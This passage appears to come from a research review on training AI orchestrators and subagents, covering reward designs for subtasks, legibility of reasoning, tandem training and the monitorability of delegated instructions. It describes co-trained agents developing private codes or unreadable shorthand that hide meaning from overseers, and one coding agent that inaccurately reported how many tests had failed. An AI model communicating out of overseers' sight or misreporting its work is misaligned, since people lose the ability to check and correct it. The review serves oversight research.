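| RAO (pass or fail) | 68.93% | 51.93% |
| RAO with leaf coverage | 68.93% | 51.33% |
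| RAO with training in writing criteria | 72.47% | 45.62% |
| Scores from untrained criteria | 72.26% | 51.10% |
| Scores from trained criteria | 74.84% | 60.26% |
| Full SERA (trained criteria and leaf coverage) | 74.31% | 65.07% |

The full method gained 5.38 points over RAO in the crafting game and 13.14 in the kitchen. Most of the gain came from training the model to write criteria and then using them as the reward. Adding leaf coverage to RAO made no difference, but adding it to trained criteria lowered the crafting score by half a point and raised the kitchen score by 4.81. In the kitchen, success on the hardest tasks rose from 5.43% to 22.86%, while success on medium ones fell from 92.57% to 84.95%. A reward for the shape of the tree may therefore help when subtasks depend on one another, but the results are mixed.

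The trained criteria also worked slightly better in the crafting game than criteria written and applied by a much stronger outside model (74.84% against 73.10%), though the difference is close to the variation between runs. Using one fixed set of criteria for all subtasks did worse, at 67.77%. In the kitchen game, SERA called an outside judge about 36,000 times during training, compared with about 148,000 times for RAO. Lyu and colleagues point out that they tested only one small model on two artificial games.

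### A list of subtasks written by people

The completeness reward in E³-Orch accepts any subtasks the orchestrator invents, as long as they fit the format. In *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026) instead wrote a short list of weighted subtasks for each kind of task. Their method, RLDS, trains a single agent that doesn't delegate. For FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes, the list includes planning a path (0.35), recognising holes (0.25) and avoiding invalid moves at the edges (0.10).

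After each attempt, the model grades itself from 1 to 5 on every subtask and names the step that decided how it went. The grades divide up the reward for the attempt but can't increase the total. With grades g, subtask k receives

r_k = R · (g_k − 1) / Σ (g_j − 1).

If an attempt receives a reward of 0.4 and its grades on three subtasks are 5, 3 and 1, the subtasks' shares of the reward are 0.267, 0.133 and 0. Training compares each share with the group's average for that subtask, multiplies the difference by the subtask's weight, and concentrates the credit around the deciding step. An agent that collects the right objects but misreads the experiment can then get credit for the first part and a penalty for the second.

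The weights give the designers' opinions some influence on training. Suppose two FrozenLake attempts both earn a reward of 1. In the first, the whole reward goes to planning a path, and in the second it goes to avoiding invalid moves. After weighting, the rewards are 0.35 and 0.10, so training favours the first attempt although the game rewards both equally.

RLDS outperformed ordinary reward training by 11.5 points on ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments, and by 9.8 on FrozenLake. Its gains on two research tasks were within the noise. Terzolo and colleagues attribute the difference between tasks to how much the grades vary across subtasks. Dividing the reward adds little if an attempt goes well or badly on all subtasks at once.

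The list makes the names readable, but it doesn't guarantee that the model uses them in their ordinary sense. In ScienceWorld, identifying objects and ordering actions both have a weight of 0.20. If the model always swapped its grades and deciding steps for these two, every part of the attempt would receive the same credit. A model trained on a lot of English text is unlikely to do this, but the reward wouldn't correct it.

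A good list of subtasks is also hard to write. The researchers revised theirs several times for each environment, and they recommend subtasks that follow the stages of the work. When they used general skills such as "reasoning" and "tool use" instead, the model tended to pick the same step as decisive for every skill, so dividing the reward had little effect.

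## Whether delegated subtasks stay readable

Most of these rewards for delegating do not specify how a subtask should be worded. The published examples are mostly clear, but the researchers did not measure whether the wording became more or less clear during training. Researchers know more about the reasoning that models write before they answer, because several studies have tested how easy it is to follow.

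### Reasoning after outcome training

Sullivan and Koller trained three small models by reward, and two of them wrote reasoning that was harder to follow than that of their counterparts trained on written solutions. These two models solved few problems, which might have explained the gap, so the researchers also compared them with saved versions of their counterparts that scored about as well. The gap was at least as large. In one answer, a reward-trained model confused the cost of grooming a dog with the cost of the dog, which the question never gave.

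Strange-looking reasoning can still be useful to the model. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2025 study by Arun Jose, who found that models did considerably worse when he removed the parts of their reasoning that looked like nonsense. They also describe DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reward-trained model that switched between English and Chinese. A penalty for switching made its reasoning easier to read but lowered its performance. Here the readable version earned less reward, so a tiny bonus for clarity would not be enough to favour it.

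A penalty for length also changes which words a model uses. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) reports that models trained to write shorter reasoning used the word "but" less often, and used it more again when training went back to rewarding accuracy. Readers rely on such words to notice that an argument has changed direction. When the compression training went on too long, accuracy collapsed, so the reward sets some limit on how much a model can leave out. But that limit depends on how much text the model needs to reach the right answer, and a person may need more to follow the reasoning.

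### Whether weaker models can use the reasoning

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weak models could use a stronger model's reasoning. They gave two small models the beginning of the reasoning and asked them to finish the problem. They repeated this with longer and longer portions of the reasoning and averaged the small models' accuracy over all the lengths.

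Suppose a small model solves 20%, 40%, 60% and 100% of the problems after reading a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the reasoning. The score is the average, 55%. If it instead solves 20% at each of the first three points and 100% at the last, the score is 40%, because most of the reasoning didn't help.

The researchers collected about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 open models, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law school logic puzzles. They scored only problems that all the stronger models had solved:

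| Usefulness to weak models (1 = best) | Model | Accuracy | Length (1 = shortest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 10 |
| 2 | OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 12 |
| 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 11 |
| 4 | QwQ-32B | 51% | 9 |
| 5 | Qwen3-8B | 57% | 7 |
| 6 | Qwen3-4B | 64% | 7 |
| 7 | Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 1 |
| 8 | Gemma-3-27B | 53% | 2 |
| 9 | GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 5 |
| 10 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 68% | 6 |
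| 11 | GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 4 |
| 12 | Magistral-Small | 62% | 2 |

The most accurate model ranked eleventh for usefulness, but the two models with the next-best accuracy after the GPT-OSS pair ranked first and third. The correlation between accuracy and usefulness was weak, at −0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1, though Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the best models write reasoning that is hard for weaker ones to use. Length had a stronger correlation with usefulness, at 0.68, and the six models that wrote the most were also the six most useful. Length doesn't fully explain the ranking, which stayed fairly similar when the researchers adjusted for it.

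The 12 models differ in many ways besides their training, and the study didn't compare any model before and after outcome training, so it can't show that the reward made the reasoning less useful. It does suggest that a length penalty, such as the one in SELFCEST, could make a model's text harder for weaker readers to use.

Roytburg and colleagues also asked small models to judge whether reasoning reached the right answer. In mathematics, the small models raised fewer false alarms about reasoning that ranked as more useful. On science questions, this link disappeared after adjustment for length, probably because a small model can't check facts it doesn't know. A supervisor who reads subtasks from an unfamiliar field would have the same problem. The usefulness scores were also almost unrelated to those of three existing reward models, so adding one of those models to training would do little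 to encourage useful reasoning.

Text that helps a model may also be unclear to people. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models on different kinds of reasoning for questions about dates and events. For three of the four, reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1 led to the most accurate answers. They then asked 100 people, 25 for each kind, to rate the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning got the lowest ratings for clarity, at about 3.4 out of 5. Correct steps generated by a simple program got the highest, but training on them was among the least effective options. DeepSeek-R1 came third in the ranking above, so the same model's writing can rank differently with weak models than with people, although the two studies used different questions.

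### How far instructions resemble reasoning

The same network often writes both the reasoning and the subtask instructions, using the same patterns learned from human text, and a reward for the final answer scores neither directly. The main difference is which model reads them. During training, usually only the model that wrote a chain of thought reads it, and that model keeps changing. A subagent reads the instructions, and it may be a frozen model or a copy that learns along with the orchestrator. Results about reasoning therefore apply better to systems like SELFCEST, whose subagents learn too, than to the Conductor, whose subagents are frozen.

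When a capable model writes notes for itself, others may be able to read them only partly. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, describes an OpenAI model that plays unfamiliar games and chooses which notes to carry forward. The model developed a shorthand, with plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Someone looking at the game could work out that 8 and 10 are colours of moving parts and that 3 and 2 are lengths, but the note means little without the screen. ARC Prize doesn't show that outcome training caused the shorthand.

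Designers may also treat reasoning and subtask instructions differently. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that the company tries not to supervise its models' reasoning, so that training gives them no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. A designer could reward clear subtask instructions without supervising the reasoning, but the reward could still change the reasoning because the same weights produce both.

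### Training with a partner that cannot change

Swapping two messages leaves the reward unchanged only if the sender and receiver both adopt the swap. In the task with two exits, if the manager and worker learn together, "left" can come to mean right and the worker still reaches the open exit every time. If the worker is fixed and takes "left" to mean left, a manager using the swapped messages always sends it to the closed exit, and the return falls from 1 to 0.

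In the formula for renaming messages, changing only the manager's half alters the worker's actions, unless the worker responds to the swapped messages in the same way. Keeping the worker fixed therefore removes the freedom to rename messages, but it doesn't determine how to split the task. A fixed worker that can walk to any named position still allows all 512 splits of the corridor.

*Tandem Training for Language Models* (West, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains a *senior* model to write solutions together with a frozen *junior* model, which is usually weaker. A coin toss decides which model writes each word. The reward depends on whether the joint solution is right, so the senior does better if the junior can continue from whatever the senior has written.

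In the main experiment, the senior had learned to write calculations in a special notation with double angle brackets, which the junior didn't use. The share of the senior's answers with this notation fell from 99% to 0% within 20 updates. When the senior trained on its own solutions in the same way, the share stayed at 99%. In other runs the junior worked in German, French, Serbian or Bulgarian, and the senior switched from English to the junior's language within 50 to 80 updates. Training with a fixed partner therefore makes the senior's text suit that partner, and the text suits people only if the partner reads roughly as they do.

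The senior's accuracy fell from 39% before training to 33% when the notation disappeared, compared with 24% for the junior. Training without the junior also lowered accuracy, so the handovers may not have caused the drop. In the main experiment, training made every word of a successful solution more likely, including the junior's, so the senior could have dropped its notation by copying the junior. The notation also disappeared when the researchers gave the junior's words less weight, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

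Jiao, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained only on the senior's own words. Their junior was a copy of the senior from before reward training. They compared the method with ordinary reward training, and with ordinary training plus a KL penalty for moving away from the junior. The figures are the percentage of competition mathematics problems that the senior solved in at least one of four attempts:

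| Training | Senior alone | Taking turns with the junior | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.56 | 52.40 | 94.3% |
| Ordinary, weak penalty (β = 0.001) | 55.24 | 52.09 | 94.3% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty (β = 0.1) | 50.15 | 49.15 | 98.0% |
| Tandem | 54.85 | 54.74 | 99.8% |

Tandem training preserved the gain from reward training while keeping the reasoning easier for the junior to continue. The strong penalty lowered the score by about five points. Each score is uncertain by about two points, so tandem training's advantage over ordinary training when working with the junior is small. The tandem-trained senior's words were also easier for the junior to predict. Ordinary training led to more headings and bold labels, while tandem training led to more phrases connecting one step to the next. Tandem training took 9.4 hours instead of 7.8 to reach its best version.

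Jiao and colleagues caution that a successful handover doesn't prove the junior model understood the reasoning, because that model might have corrected a mistake or solved its part independently. Still, outcome training can evidently favour text that another model can use, if that model helps earn the reward.

An orchestrator with frozen subagents, as in Kimi K2.5, is in a similar position to the senior. But designers have a reason to train the subagents too. *Large Language Models over Networks* (2026) reports that an agent trained against a fixed partner learns to act independently, and that real cooperation appears only when all the agents train together. West and colleagues suggest that training both partners may require extra constraints to keep them from developing private codes.

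### Whether subagents need clear instructions anyway

Training makes clearer instructions more likely when an orchestrator's subagents are fixed, understand only ordinary language and depend on the instruction to know what to do. A subagent that can't understand its instruction will then do the wrong thing, and the final answer will be wrong.

It fails when the orchestrator and subagent learn together, because the subagent can learn whatever the orchestrator writes, as the second translation agent did with "punk". *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), which reviews work on agents that train together, says that when communication is limited or penalised, the reward favours sending only the distinctions the partner needs. If a Lisbon helper only ever does one of eight jobs, three symbols with two possible values each are enough to tell it which one (2³ = 8), and the message doesn't need to explain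 the job to an outsider.

Frozen weights don't entirely prevent this, because the subagent's prompt may still change. The two frozen models that Anand and colleagues studied learned a code through their prompts. A subagent may also understand text that people can't. Sullivan and Koller describe work by Zhu and colleagues (2026), who used prompts to compress text until people couldn't read it, with little effect on how well language models could use it. So the reward at most requires instructions that the subagent can use, which people may not always be able to read.

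Sometimes a subagent doesn't need specific instructions. When the Conductor's workers got the same general request instead of specific subtasks, their scores hardly changed on three of the four subjects. Unclear subtasks would have barely affected the reward on those subjects.

### What clear instructions cost

*Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) measured the overhead of clearer delegation when the work is already correct. The study gave coding agents ten small tasks, such as fixing a bug that made tests fail or updating documentation. Some agents got an ordinary request like one a colleague might write. Others got a *delegation contract*, a document that listed the goal, the files the agent could change, the forbidden actions, the tests to run and the evidence to report. A few got a contract with a fixed template for the report.

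All 64 runs passed hidden tests, and no agent changed a file it shouldn't have. Three model reviewers, who didn't know which request an agent had received, scored each piece of work from 1 to 5. Compared with an ordinary request, a contract raised the average score for evidence from 3.90 to 4.73. It improved the score in 22 of 30 matched pairs and lowered it in none. Agents gave reasons for each changed file in 93% of runs with a contract and 7% of runs without one. All agents wrote a section on remaining risks when the template required one, and none did otherwise.

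The contracts made the work easier to review but no more correct, and they used 13% more tokens and 38% more time. If training gave a correct change a reward of 1 and subtracted 0.01 for every thousand tokens, then on Schmalbach's averages the ordinary request would receive 1 − 0.201 = 0.799 and the contract 1 − 0.227 = 0.773. This reward would favor the ordinary request because it counts the tokens used to produce the evidence but not how much the evidence helps a reviewer. Under the KL penalty with β = 0.01, a pretrained model that was equally likely to choose either would end up more than 13 times as likely to choose the ordinary request as the contract.

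A bonus of more than 0.026 for good evidence would reverse the preference, so readability lowered the reward only modestly here. Contracts might make up for that loss on harder tasks, where a misunderstanding could lead to a wrong result, but these tasks were too easy to show that. All the reviewers were models from the same family as the agents, so the trial doesn't show how much the contracts would help people.

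### Writing the strategy out in words

Ordinary training stores what a model learns in its weights, where nobody can read it directly. *Prompt optimisation* leaves the weights fixed while a program rewrites the model's instructions, tests the new version and keeps it if it scores better. An orchestrator trained this way would have its new rules for dividing work in its prompt, where a person could read and edit them.

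The harder game that Anand and colleagues studied shows both the benefit and a limit. An object had three letters with six possible values each, so there were 6³ = 216 objects. The message had eight symbols from an alphabet of two, which gives 2⁸ = 256 messages. Three separate letters would need three symbols each, or nine in total, so the pair had to turn the whole object into one number. For example, if the letters stand for 2, 0 and 5, the number in base six is

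2 · 36 + 0 · 6 + 5 = 77,

which is 01001101 in binary. In successful runs, the models could still communicate after the researchers removed their record of recent rounds, because the rule was in their prompts. A supervisor would need to read both the prompts and the messages.

A prompt also records only what optimisation added. If the model already divided work alphabetically, the prompt would not need an instruction to do so. An optimiser that tries random strings of characters could find one that works but means nothing to people, so it helps to have a language model write the changes. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, in which case training the weights could earn more reward.

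### When a clear subtask is not faithful

A subtask that everyone can read may not describe the work. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes *legibility*, how well a person can follow written reasoning, from *coverage*, whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. Reasoning in a language the reader doesn't know can score 0 for legibility and full marks for coverage. Neither score measures whether the reasoning agrees with the final answer.

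One of Schmalbach's agents fixed a program correctly but reported that four tests had been failing, when only two had. Two of the three reviewers noticed. Because the mistake was only in the report, a reward for passing tests would have given the agent full marks.

Subtasks have one advantage over private reasoning because a subagent often leaves a record of its actions. Schmalbach could compare the files each agent had changed with the files it was allowed to change. For the Lisbon trip, a supervisor could compare the instruction "find a hotel near the river" with the websites the helper opened.

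A supervisor could also change only the instruction. If the helper is asked for a hotel in the hills and still returns one near the river, something other than the instruction is guiding its work. If it returns one in the hills, the words had their usual effect in that case, though the helper may also have done things the instruction didn't mention.
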